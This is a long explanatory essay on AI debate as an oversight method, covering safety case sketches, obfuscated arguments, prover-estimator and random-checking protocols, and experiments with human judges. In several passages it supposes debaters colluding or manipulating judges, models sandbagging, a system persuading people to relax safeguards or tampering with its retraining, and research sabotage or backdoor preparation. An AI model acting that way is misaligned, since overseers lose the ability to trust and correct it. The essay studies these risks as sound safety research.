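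The ministry can sometimes lower the stakes, for example by starting with a small, reversible round of purchases. The official could then presume the verdict correct for that round alone. The ministry must also count the harm to everyone affected. The calculation for expense claims would look the same for £100 hardship grants, but wrongly refusing a grant could do a claimant far more than £100 worth of harm.

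There is also a technical gap. Mathematicians have proved a √T bound for convex problems, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. In a convex problem, training cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but worse than the best one. Christiano nevertheless expects something similar to hold for neural networks, and wrote in 2021 that the experiments he knew of broadly fitted this expectation.

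### Harm in small pieces

Christiano thinks a situation can be unsafe even when each decision is low-stakes. Even if safeguards ensured that every big change took thousands of small steps, things could still go badly wrong one step at a time, without people understanding any of the steps.

Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, describes how this might happen in research. Each of a system's answers could be reasonable, while together they steer researchers away from a promising direction or prepare a company's code for later backdoors. Buhl and colleagues accept that a debate about whether a paper contains untrue claims might miss claims that are true but misleading. Debating each step of the work helps somewhat, and the team is looking for other methods.

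This weakens the case for relying on verdicts in bulk, because the error rate ε counts only wrong answers. A report slanted by forty defensible choices might contain no answer that a judge would mark wrong. More generally, as Holland and colleagues argue, a correct verdict does not guarantee that everything else the arguments convey to the judge is reliable.

### Is research cheap to get wrong?

Buhl and colleagues confine their sketch to factual and conceptual questions about AI research. A sealed data centre limits what the system can do. They expect judges to have fewer moral and emotional biases about such questions than about most others, but they still expect faulty reasoning and other cognitive biases.

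One use they have in mind is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people want. A contained early system might help make later, more dangerous ones safe. This plan looks much riskier in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which three of the four people behind the sketch co-wrote a year later. The paper points out that a company must eventually combine its research into one estimate of whether the next system is safe to use, and that this estimate can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound.

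Suppose five studies all suggest that the next system is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, all five will mislead together only once in 100,000 cases. If all five rely on one test that has a 10 per cent chance of being worthless, they will mislead together about one time in ten. AI systems that do research are especially likely to share mistakes when they share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Bowkis and colleagues write that debate and recursive reward modelling may not work in such cases, because neither has a good way to combine correlated evidence.

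In most sciences, later work corrects mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity undermined it. But a company that wrongly judges an AI system safe may release it before anybody finds the error, and the harm could be catastrophic.

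So the stakes depend more on how an answer is used than on its subject. A wrong answer about storing results wastes some computing time, but a wrong answer about a safety test can do serious harm if the company relies on it when deciding whether to release a model. A company that presumed research verdicts correct would have to track where they were later used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a related criticism of alignment safety cases in general. It argues that safety cases in safety-critical industries help engineers reduce hazards throughout a system's life, and that alignment work has rarely given enough attention to that purpose.

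### What a correct answer about values would be

The sketch also excludes questions that call for value judgements, as the official's question does. Suppose the bond purchases cut unemployment by a percentage point but also made homes more expensive. Whether the policy "worked" then depends on how much one person's job matters compared with another's rent. Nobody can set an upper limit on the error rate for such questions without first defining what counts as an error.

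Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggest that the right answer is the one a person would give with her biases corrected, all the world's knowledge available and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. By this standard, the official could be mistaken about her own values, and a debate might bring her closer to the answer she would reach on reflection. But Irving and Askell are unsure the idea is well defined for real people, and they expect people and cultures to disagree even after such reflection. A verdict could be right for the official and wrong for her minister, so anyone presuming it correct would have to say whose values it should reflect.

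Another possibility is that the answer is right because a proper debate produced it. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, summarises the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between imperfect and pure procedural justice. A criminal trial is imperfect because the right outcome is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no set of rules always achieves it. In a lottery, which is an example of pure procedural justice, nobody deserves to win beforehand, and the result is fair because the draw was fair.

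A debate about whether the purchases cut unemployment is like the trial, because the debaters can follow every rule and still leave the official with the wrong answer. A presumption of correctness suits this kind of procedure, whose verdicts can be false.

If a debate about values were like a lottery, critics could challenge its verdict only by arguing that somebody had broken the rules, not by showing that the verdict was false. There would be no error rate to measure, and we could presume only that the debate had followed its rules.

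A debate before one official does not obviously have that status. A lottery is fair because every ticket has the same chance, but the tenants and the unemployed had no part in this debate, and another judge might have ruled the other way. Giving these groups a say might make the verdict more legitimate. That would be what Ullmann-Margalit calls a moral or procedural ground for acting on the verdict, which experiments on judges' accuracy could not provide.

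One commenter on the online version of the sketch that UK AISI published distinguishes questions whose true answer takes a lot of computation to find from questions that have no true answer, where people have to deliberate about what they want. The commenter puts ethics in the second group, but also sympathises with the worry that the wrong kind of moral deliberation could waste most of the future's value. If a way of deliberating can be wrong, following it does not make the result right, and choosing between procedures requires some further standard.

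Irving and Askell suggest that an AI system facing such a disagreement should choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or hand the question back to people. The official could use the debate to settle what happened to unemployment and leave the trade-off to her minister. This won't completely separate facts from values, because choosing between the headline rate and long-term unemployment partly depends on whose hardship counts.

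### Moving to higher stakes

Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. They see the lack of assurance that models aren't holding back as a major gap, and they expect good human judgement to be among the hardest things to secure. In the online discussion, Buhl, writing as Marie_DB, called the low-stakes claim the weakest part of the sketch because the company might not keep to its safeguards. For instance, the system might have persuaded people to relax them or tampered with its own retraining. She described the low-stakes claim as a stopgap, since the team ultimately wants an argument for high-stakes uses.

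When a single error can be ruinous, the third of the four claims fails because retraining after a disaster comes too late, and the fourth fails by definition. Buhl and colleagues tentatively suggest two repairs. One is to debate and retrain on many candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. The ministry's system might draft fifty budgets, and a mistake in a draft would waste only computing time. This might repair the third claim, but it would only partly repair the fourth, because the budget finally chosen could still contain a ruinous error.

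The other idea is to get more out of the evidence for the first two claims. A method developed to catch models that hold back, by finding situations in which a model would behave badly, might also show developers how the model would act in real use. Buhl and colleagues also find it plausible that judges miss serious errors less often than trivial ones, so the remaining errors would do little harm. Nobody has shown this, and it will not always be true. Leaving out a single year can reverse a report's conclusion and may be no easier to spot than a misplaced comma.

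## The case against any presumption

If judges miss serious errors as easily as trivial ones, the official might refuse to presume any verdict correct, whatever the method's design or record. Much of this case comes from the online discussion of Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch. In one detailed comment, a participant accepts that debate could be useful for AI systems at some levels of ability, but doubts that it could provide guarantees for the worst case.

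### Does the full computation find the truth?

A debate stands in for a full tree of arguments and is only as trustworthy as that tree. UK AISI hypothesises that the tree would give correct answers about AI research. The commenter asks why anyone should believe this, since putting a reasonable person at each leaf might make the whole tree behave reasonably or might lead to "something crazy".

Reasonable steps can lead to an absurd conclusion, as in the ancient puzzle about heaps of sand. Suppose the report's defender argues that ten years of monthly figures are enough to measure the effect of bond purchases, and that removing one month never turns enough data into too little. A judge who sees only one step, such as the one from 84 months to 83, would sensibly accept it. After 119 such steps, the defender has reached the conclusion that one month of figures is enough.

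Here the critic can point to the conclusion, which anyone can see is wrong. The official lacks this protection when she cannot recognise a conclusion as absurd, and those are the conclusions she needs a debate for. It would help if judges reported small doubts instead of just answering yes. A judge who is 99.5 per cent sure of each step, with independent doubts, should be only about 55 per cent sure that all 119 are correct. But anyone would find it hard to tell 99.5 per cent confidence from certainty.

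Irving does not claim that the tree must be right. He divides the safety of debate into two questions: whether every slightly altered version of the full computation is safe, and whether training produces one of those versions. A bias that people share can make the answer to the first question no, regardless of training. His example is that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Suppose a scheme needs all twenty of its independent parts to work, and each has a 95 per cent chance of working. The scheme then has a 36 per cent chance. If every judge puts each part at 97 per cent, which seems reasonable, the tree's estimate is 54 per cent, and the scheme seems more likely to work than not.

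Irving thinks some protocols might withstand some kinds of shared error. Wei Dai, in the same discussion, worries that debaters will also push judges towards questions unlike any they have considered before. Neither assumes that the rules of debate can guarantee the truth of the full computation.

Another commenter cannot see how a debate could approximate a proof of the effects of decisions such as releasing the next AI system or setting up a new form of governance, because predicting them may mean simulating a world so complex that no shortcut exists. A debate probably couldn't, but the ministry has never had a proof that any policy would work. The objection therefore counts more against certainty than against using a debate to compare two forecasts.

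### Knowledge that resists argument

Wentworth and Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to a problem that splits neatly into parts, but even such a problem may depend on knowledge that nobody can put into an argument. Paul Christiano's example is unsupervised translation. An AI model learns from huge amounts of text in English and in another language, with no translations between them, and no person knows both languages. The model may come to understand both well, but nobody can check its translations.

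Suppose a debate depends on whether a word in the other language means "reluctant" or "lazy". The right reading is "reluctant", and the model has seen the word in 10,000 sentences. The context fits "reluctant" slightly better in 52 per cent of them and "lazy" slightly better in 48 per cent. If "lazy" were right, the percentages would be reversed. If the sentences are independent, together they favour "reluctant" by about 80 trillion to one, so the model can be practically certain.

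Each debater can quote perhaps ten sentences, and on that evidence the two readings are equally well supported. The debater defending "lazy" can pick the ten most vivid of 4,800 sentences and add a simple rule, for example, that the word shares a root with the word for sleep. The honest debater can only reply that "reluctant" fits better across everything it has read, so a judge who rewards the better argument will choose the wrong reading.

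The honest debater could instead ask the judge to count. To be 95 per cent sure of telling 52 per cent from 48, the judge would have to assess about 1,700 randomly chosen sentences. She cannot read the language, but she would need to know which meaning fitted each sentence better.

UK AISI treats this kind of knowledge mainly as a limit on which questions debate can answer. It worries more about false claims that debaters can defend compellingly. In the translation example, the first problem makes the second worse, since the false reading wins partly because there is no good argument against it. An honest debater who says it doesn't know only makes debate less useful, but a dishonest one has no reason to say so. UK AISI leaves open how many questions about AI research involve this kind of knowledge.

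In principle, almost any inference from experience can become a deduction. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. The commenter who asked about the full computation dismisses this method because real debaters could not argue about such a calculation.

A more practical reply came up when Filan (2021) interviewed Beth Barnes, who discussed how a technique called imitative generalisation could supplement debate. An AI writes notes, z, that help people predict data they can check. Training looks for the notes with the highest value of

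log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the notes before seeing the data. The second term adds up how well a person using the notes predicts each outcome yᵢ from its context xᵢ. For the foreign language, z could be a dictionary and a grammar, and the data could be sentences with a word left out. A dictionary that gave "lazy" would lead to slightly worse predictions on average, and over 10,000 sentences the difference would be detectable.

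The debaters could then argue from the dictionary, and the judge would have a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on anyone's eloquence. This only works for knowledge the model can put into notes that people can use, so a debater relying on a feel for the language that no dictionary captures would still lose.

### A contest in persuasion

One commenter doubts that two superhuman debaters would convey subtle truths to the judge, and expects a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" instead. Training rewards whichever debater the judge picks as the winner.

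A simple statistical model supports the worry. Suppose an argument's effect on the official is the sum of its soundness and its power to sway her for irrelevant reasons, and that these are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. A debater tries out many arguments and uses the one with the greatest effect. On average, the most persuasive of ten arguments looks 1.1 units sounder than it is. The gap grows to 2.3 units with a thousand arguments and 3.4 with a million.

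Soundness rises by the same amounts, so a harder search still finds better arguments, though it also widens the gap between how sound they seem and how sound they are. The outcome is worse if rare arguments sway people enormously. A wide search will tend to find those, and the winning argument may be hardly sounder than average.

An opponent searching just as hard for the other side might cancel out the effect. *The "AI Debate" Debate* expresses doubt that an opponent makes much difference, because a person may be almost as likely to end up trusting one of two AI systems as to trust a single one. One precaution it considers is to start with very short exchanges and lengthen them only until they begin to be useful. However, a length that is safe for one topic may be dangerous for another.

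Marie_DB replies that honesty is more likely to win in recursive debate, where the debaters narrow the dispute to one subclaim, than in ordinary human debates. In a long speech, a debater can bury a manipulative claim among many others. If a speech makes 40 claims, one of them false, and the official has time to check four at random, she has a 10 per cent chance of finding the false one. In a recursive debate, the opponent can direct her straight to it, and a debater loses if even one inconsistency is exposed.

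That advantage depends on the opponent finding the false claim, which obfuscated arguments prevent, and on the official recognising that it is false. A manipulator would rather dispute the claim she is most likely to misjudge. The advantage also depends on the debate's rules. Cross-examination penalises a debater for inconsistency between claims at the same level of the argument, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol UK AISI had in mind for its sketch, does not. UK AISI hopes that later protocols can combine elements of both.

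The reply gives a reason to prefer some forms of debate to others, but it does not show that the honest side wins when both sides are far more capable than the judge. Marie_DB was "pretty unsure" that it would, and wanted to see what happened once language models got better at debating.

### Full effort in training

The official takes a critic's silence as a sign that the report has no flaws. Suppose she thinks a report is as likely to be flawed as sound, and that a critic that tries its best exposes a flaw 80 per cent of the time and never invents one. If the critic stays silent, the chance of a flaw falls from 50 to 17 per cent. If there is also a 30 per cent chance that the critic is not trying and would stay silent whether or not the report is flawed, the chance of a flaw falls only to 31 per cent.

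The guarantees for debate assume that training has brought out the debaters' full ability. Training can only reward what a model does, so it cannot reinforce a good objection that the model never makes. One commenter compares the debaters to prisoners whose captors make them argue before another prisoner. The prisoners might all do better by cooperating against their captors.

Marie_DB shares the worry about debaters colluding. She answers that a debater who keeps quiet about a flaw gives up the reward for pointing it out. If developers could show that the debaters had no substantial reward left to gain, they would have some evidence against collusion, but nobody yet knows how to show this. She also worries that the debaters might collude with the judge, but thinks a much less capable judge model might be unable to collude.

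The commenter who doubts worst-case guarantees thinks this moves most of the difficulty elsewhere. A complete solution would ensure that an AI gives people any knowledge they can verify. That is nearly the same as aligning an AI to try to give people that knowledge, and the commenter sees no reason to think this is much easier than alignment as a whole.

UK AISI answers that developers would at least have a clearer target. They would need to show only that the model is not giving up much reward on a known objective, without having to define or detect scheming. That is a real advantage for research, though the problem may be just as hard to solve. The two sides are closer on partial solutions, since the commenter thinks handling some cases is very doable for models of limited ability.

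Training could also fall short without any concealment. The tree of possible arguments is exponentially large, and the same commenter expects debaters to keep improving with more training, so developers may never see a clear sign that they have trained enough. UK AISI's evidence on this point is that computers can efficiently solve some games in which one player commits to a strategy first, if the game is small enough to write out as a table. UK AISI calls this evidence weak because a debate between language models cannot be written out that way.

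### No weight, or no default

Some of these objections, if right, leave a verdict with no weight. If the better manipulator always wins and is equally likely to be on either side, an official who was 60 per cent confident in the report before the debate should still be 60 per cent confident after it. The commenter who predicts a tug-of-war comes close to this view of superhuman debaters. That commenter also expects little or no stable period in which AI is capable enough to help substantially but not yet radically superhuman, so a good record from weaker debaters would give little reassurance about superhuman ones. Marie_DB is more optimistic that such a period will come, and that debate could then help catch subtle sabotage of research while other safeguards deal with cruder threats.

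Someone can doubt the guarantees and still use verdicts as evidence. The commenter who raised most of those doubts still thinks debate might be useful at some levels of capability. Another expects it to work for systems capable enough to do useful research, but expects the judges, human or simulated, to become the weak point once systems are powerful enough. UK AISI itself suggests combining the argument from debate with independent evidence, such as behavioural tests, because a decent safety case might survive flaws in each part.

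An official who accepts only the doubts about guarantees can still let a verdict raise her confidence in the report. But she does not need to find a fault in the verdict before declining to act on it.

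## Whether the honest side can show where an argument fails

The critic in a debate has less freedom than the official. Under the usual rules, the critic wins by pointing to the step that is wrong, but it may know that a report is wrong without being able to find that step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials that ran into this problem. People played every role, and the debaters argued about physics questions before judges who knew less physics. Judges recruited from an online platform did badly at first, partly because they weren't paying attention. The researchers then kept only those who got all five questions right on a reasoning test and at least one easy physics problem wrong.

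### What the trials fixed

Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop each one.

| What the dishonest debater did | New rule |
|---|---|
| Gave evasive answers and steered away from weak points | Both sides state definite claims, and the debate moves to one disputed claim at a time |
| Made true claims that were misleading together | The opponent may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
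| Used a vague term and chose its meaning later | The opponent may question a copy of the debater saved when the term first came up |
| Raised the same question again and again | Choosing the next topic costs points |
| Overstated how sure a claim was | Debaters state probabilities, and the score depends on how accurate they are |

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so in the trials a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the vague statement could answer instead.

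The last rule matters because a simple vote rewards overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99 per cent. In 98 cases out of 100, the dishonest debater will look slightly more accurate than an honest one who says 98 per cent. If the score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, the exaggeration gains 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, an average loss of about 0.09 points.

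### One false step that nobody can find

These rules did not stop dishonest debaters from building what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. Both sides know that such an argument contains an error, but neither can feasibly locate it.

A debater builds one by picking a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right, and about as likely true as false if it is wrong. The debater asserts both the subclaim and that it implies the answer, then defends each in the same way. In Barnes and Christiano's formal-logic version, each round doubles the number of claims, and exactly one is always false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and one picked at random is true 99.9 per cent of the time.

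Factoring gives a clear example. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. If it were, 2 raised to the power 8,050 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 8,051. It leaves 2,274, so her claim is false, but the test does not show what divides 8,051. Any number greater than 1 that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, here about 89.7, so Alice splits her claim into four.

| Alice's subclaim | True or false |
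|---|---|
| No factor from 2 to 23 | True |
| No factor from 24 to 45 | True |
| No factor from 46 to 67 | True |
| No factor from 68 to 89 | False, since 8,051 = 83 × 97 |

Bob can find the 83 by trying every number. The same test takes a computer a moment on RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, but no publicly known method can factor it in a feasible time. Bob would know that one of Alice's ranges contained a factor, but choosing the right range at every split would amount to factoring the number. If he guesses wrong, the debate ends at a true statement and Alice wins.

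In the debate about counting primes, by contrast, Bob could work out which half of a range Alice had miscounted. The theorem behind that debate assumes both sides have unlimited computing power, which would let Bob factor RSA-2048 too.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice. An honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, so failing to find a factor proves little. They were more worried by their physics questions. For every question they studied, they thought a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one.

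### What the judge sees

In both cases the judge sees a long argument. One debater says it probably contains no serious error, and the other says it probably does but can't say where. Every step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step will be if it is obfuscated. If one of 1,024 claims is false, a judge who checks 50 at random has about a 5 per cent chance of finding it. For a 95 per cent chance, the judge must check 973, and a judge who can check that many has little need for a debate.

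A judge cannot identify the dishonest argument by its length, because honest arguments can be long too. In two honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out, less than half of the tree contained about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure to favour the honest side on a single small claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

The judge also cannot insist on hearing how the debater actually reached the answer. An expert who has solved hundreds of similar problems may see at once that a method will work, but has to give a layperson a much longer argument with no shortcuts. That experience may not help the expert find an error in the longer argument.

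Amplification has the same weakness. If the official splits her question into parts and the assistant cannot answer some of them, she may get a wrong result that she can't tell from a right one without going through the whole tree of sub-questions.

One attempted fix was to test whether Alice could do what she claimed. In the factoring case, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain a factor of the product. He would know the answer, so he could catch her if she was only pretending to know it. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives examples of problems where making up a similar question with a known answer is also too hard.

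### Stating odds instead of finding the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the false step, only to say how likely each step is to be false. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
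2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice scores points if his new probabilities conflict with his previous one in the direction she named, and loses points if they conflict in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
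6. When the claim is small enough, the judge rules on it directly.

In the last round, Alice's score is

a × (v − p)

where p is Bob's probability for the final claim and v is 1 if the judge finds it true and 0 if not. The number a is 1 if Alice called p too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. Bob's score is the negative of hers.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a huge number is prime and splits the claim into four subclaims, one for each range of possible factors. One range contains a factor, and the judge could somehow check a range directly. Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 75 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks a range and calls 75 per cent too low, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four, for an average gain of zero. She could do better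 only if she knew which range contains the factor. She would then pick that range, call Bob's probability too high and gain 0.75. Obfuscation no longer helps Alice, because when neither of them knows which range contains the factor, she can't find a mistake in Bob's odds.

The general version of this idea is computational indistinguishability. Bob's probabilities p are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test f that Alice has the computing power to run,

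| E[f(x, true answers, p)] − E[f(x, answers drawn from p, p)] | < δ

Here x is the question, E is the average over many questions and δ is a small number. Alice may know that Bob's odds are not the real answers, since each subclaim is either true or false, but no test she can compute reliably shows her which way they are wrong. Her score is one of these tests, so she can't gain much by lying.

To prove that such a Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with one who treats every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever one of Alice's tests distinguishes his odds from the truth, they adjust the odds so that it no longer does. With q subclaims, no such test remains after a number of adjustments proportional to 2^q ÷ δ². Bob therefore needs only modestly more computation than Alice, provided each claim is split into few subclaims. The bound on his size contains a factor of 2^(3q),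 which is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. UK AISI lists reducing such computational overhead, or proving that it is unavoidable, as an open problem.

Nobody could build Bob this way, because each adjustment uses the true answers, so training would have to produce him some other way. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train debaters using two copies of a very small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on questions about long texts. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that revealed nothing about the answer. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way training changes a model, not just to the model's size. Their experiment used only one model and at most 100 rounds of training, so it can't show whether stronger models would fail too.

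### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob can use the same odds dishonestly. Suppose Alice truthfully defends a conclusion that depends on 100 steps, all correct. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 99 per cent chance of being right. These odds are consistent with his claim that the conclusion is false. When the judge confirms a step, Alice gains only 0.01. An honest Bob facing an obfuscated argument would say the same thing, so raising Alice's reward here would also reward obfuscation.

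If Alice's conclusion instead holds whenever most of nine estimates are sound, Bob can deny it only by saying that at least five are unsound. The chances he gives the nine estimates of being unsound must then average at least 56 per cent. If all nine are sound, Alice can pick one that he gave at least a 56 per cent chance of being unsound and gain at least 0.56.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. (This ρ is unrelated to the one in the formula for low-stakes decisions.) The limit holds even if the errors are linked, for example because several estimates use the same faulty price index.

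| Argument | Errors that overturn it | ρ | Greatest chance of a wrong conclusion if each part has a 5% chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine estimates, all favourable; a majority decides | 5 of 9 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 99 papers, 66 of them favourable; a majority decides | 17 of 66 | 3.9 | 19% |
| Nine steps, all of which must hold | 1 of 9 | 9 | 45% |
| 99 papers, 50 of them favourable; a majority decides | 1 of 50 | 50 | 100% |

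Stability only limits how much damage small errors can do. A stable argument can still be false, and a correct mathematical proof with nine necessary steps is as unstable as the argument in the third row.

It also determines how quickly training can work. If each claim splits into nine parts at each of three levels, there are 729 small claims at the bottom. When ρ is 1.8, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal is proportional to 1.8³, or about 6. When ρ is 9, it is proportional to 9³, or 729, so the protocol has no advantage over checking every small claim.

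### Safe, but sometimes silent

A protocol is *complete* if true claims can win, and *sound* if false claims do not win. The theorem about prover-estimator debate covers both. If Alice knows the answers to all the subclaims and her splits are stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over d levels of splitting, whatever Bob does. If she is right only 90 per cent of the time, some Bob of limited size can hold her to about 90 per cent of that, so she earns most by being right.

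Only completeness, the property that an honest debater can win with a true answer, requires a stable argument. If Alice has a true answer but no stable argument for it, she loses just as a liar would. The guarantee covers averages over many debates, and the score in any single debate is only loosely related to the truth.

The first version of the paper, announced in June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the others. Three theorists who later joined the project found the error and repaired the theorem with the definition above.

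Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In Barnes's view, the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post, where the challenge was to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge who rejects everything that might be obfuscated avoids being fooled but still can't tell the two apart. In the terms above, Barnes had always seen the problem as one of completeness.

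Irving replied "I agree with this!" to Barnes's first comment. The announcement had already said the paper leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice, and the revised paper states that the protocol can't tell true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. So the two sides agree about what the theorem proves, though they may still differ on how many important questions it doesn't cover.

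Barnes sees two ways the problem might be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare or hard to build in practice. The honest debaters in the 2020 trials may also have relied too little on independent lines of evidence. If three independent estimates are each right 90 per cent of the time, their majority is right 97 per cent of the time. Second, someone might design a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where any flaw was. An honest debater could then win with a long, unstable argument that both sides understood well.

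### Checking at random

The protocol of Li and colleagues covers the same class of stable questions, but is simpler and has a stronger guarantee. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those parts, Bob shows this and she loses. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, so he never has to know or even estimate where the error is. They continue with that part until the judge rules on a small claim.

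He does have to choose with the right odds. He gives each part a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, while the weights together add up to no more than ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the parts she has wrong form such a set, so Bob picks one of them with a chance of at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, the chance that the debate ends at a false claim is at least

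1/ρ^d

With nine favourable estimates and majority rule, each weight is 1/5 and ρ is 1.8. Over three levels, one run exposes a false conclusion at least 17 per cent of the time. Sixteen runs, in which the judge rules on 16 of the 729 small claims, expose it at least 95 per cent of the time. If all nine had to hold at every level, reaching 95 per cent could take 2,183 runs, about three times the number of small claims.

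An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every run, so repetition does not hurt her. Honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both sides, meaning neither can do better by departing from it, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's best probabilities depend on how Alice plays, so the theorem assumes that Alice commits to a strategy before Bob chooses his. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be much easier to reach in training.

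They also prove that their protocol is close to the best possible. The proof holds even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the whole tree. If Bob and the judge look up the human ruling on m of the small claims, then however they choose those claims, there is some set of errors that would reverse the conclusion and that they would rarely find. Their chance of accepting the true conclusion can then exceed their chance of accepting the false conclusion those errors would produce by at most m/ρ^d. To be right 95 per cent of the time, they need at least 0.9 × ρ^d rulings, which is 657 of the 729 in the example where all nine parts must hold.

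This applies to each particular question, so better rules alone can't fix the unstable examples from 2020. But the result assumes that human judgement is a black box, meaning people can consult it but can't exploit how it works, and that the small claims are all different. Li and colleagues think a protocol might do better by relaxing the black-box assumption, or perhaps by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which is close to Barnes's second hope. Removing the opponent doesn't help either, since Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient single-AI method works for every such calculation.

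### Which verdicts a presumption could cover

Under the protocol of Li and colleagues, an answer could be presumed correct if Alice's argument passed the stability test and she won every one of a fixed number of runs. In the nine-estimate example, sixteen runs would let through at most 5 per cent of false answers. If 30 per cent of the system's answers were right to begin with, about 90 per cent of the accepted ones would be right, and nine more runs would raise that to about 98 per cent. These figures assume that an honest Alice can always answer the subquestions and that the judge rules correctly on the small claims.

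They also assume that the rule for combining the parts is good. A majority of nine sound estimates might indicate that bond purchases cut unemployment and still be wrong, perhaps because every published method misses the same effect. The official has to accept the majority rule before the debate starts, and checking the parts will not show her that the rule was a mistake.

The official should not presume that the report is wrong just because Alice lost the debate. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive, the debate has produced no answer. If the judge finds a false claim at the bottom of the tree, that argument has failed, but a better one may support the same conclusion. The official would then be where she was before the debate, and could choose a small, reversible round of purchases or wait for more evidence.

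A report whose conclusion depends on whether it includes 2009 would often end this way. Having a machine check parts of the argument could save some unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for those that need human judgement. The ministry could have a program verify a long chain of arithmetic, leaving only the choice of data and method to debate.

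Nobody knows how many real questions would go unanswered. Jacob Pfau suggested measuring this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof but the judge would not, and a dishonest debater could offer a correct proof that the book doesn't use. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that. If most policy questions turn out to be like this, the ministry would seldom get a verdict, though it could safely presume that any it did get were correct.

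## Whether judges choose the true answer more often after a debate

Only experiments can show how often real judges rule correctly, and most experiments use a simpler game than the theorems do. In this simpler game, two debaters defend two candidate answers in a few short speeches, and the judge picks one of the answers.

### Stories the judge cannot read

Early experiments took their questions from a reading test. Debaters who knew a long text argued over one right answer and one plausible wrong one before a judge who did not know the text. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote a convincing argument for each answer. These arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole text. Parrish and Trivedi then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't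 Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and judges did about as well without any arguments as with them.

Skilled debaters got better results. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues hired competitive debaters, about half of New York University's team according to Michael's *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations from stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies, in which a single debater was equally likely to defend the right or the wrong answer. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. According to Zhang and colleagues, judges made many of their mistakes in consultancy because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can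 quote that evidence.

When AI models replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time in debates and 80 per cent in consultancies. The 2023 models argued badly for wrong answers, so judges had less need of an opposing debater. Judges also gave the AI debaters 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with the other side's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people.

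The judges' accuracy varied a great deal. The best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. Normally, 36 correct verdicts in a row would give 95 per cent confidence that a judge is right at least 92 per cent of the time. The evidence here is weaker, because Michael and colleagues picked out these two after seeing everyone's scores. Still, a ministry that tested judges before choosing them might well do better than the average of 84 per cent.

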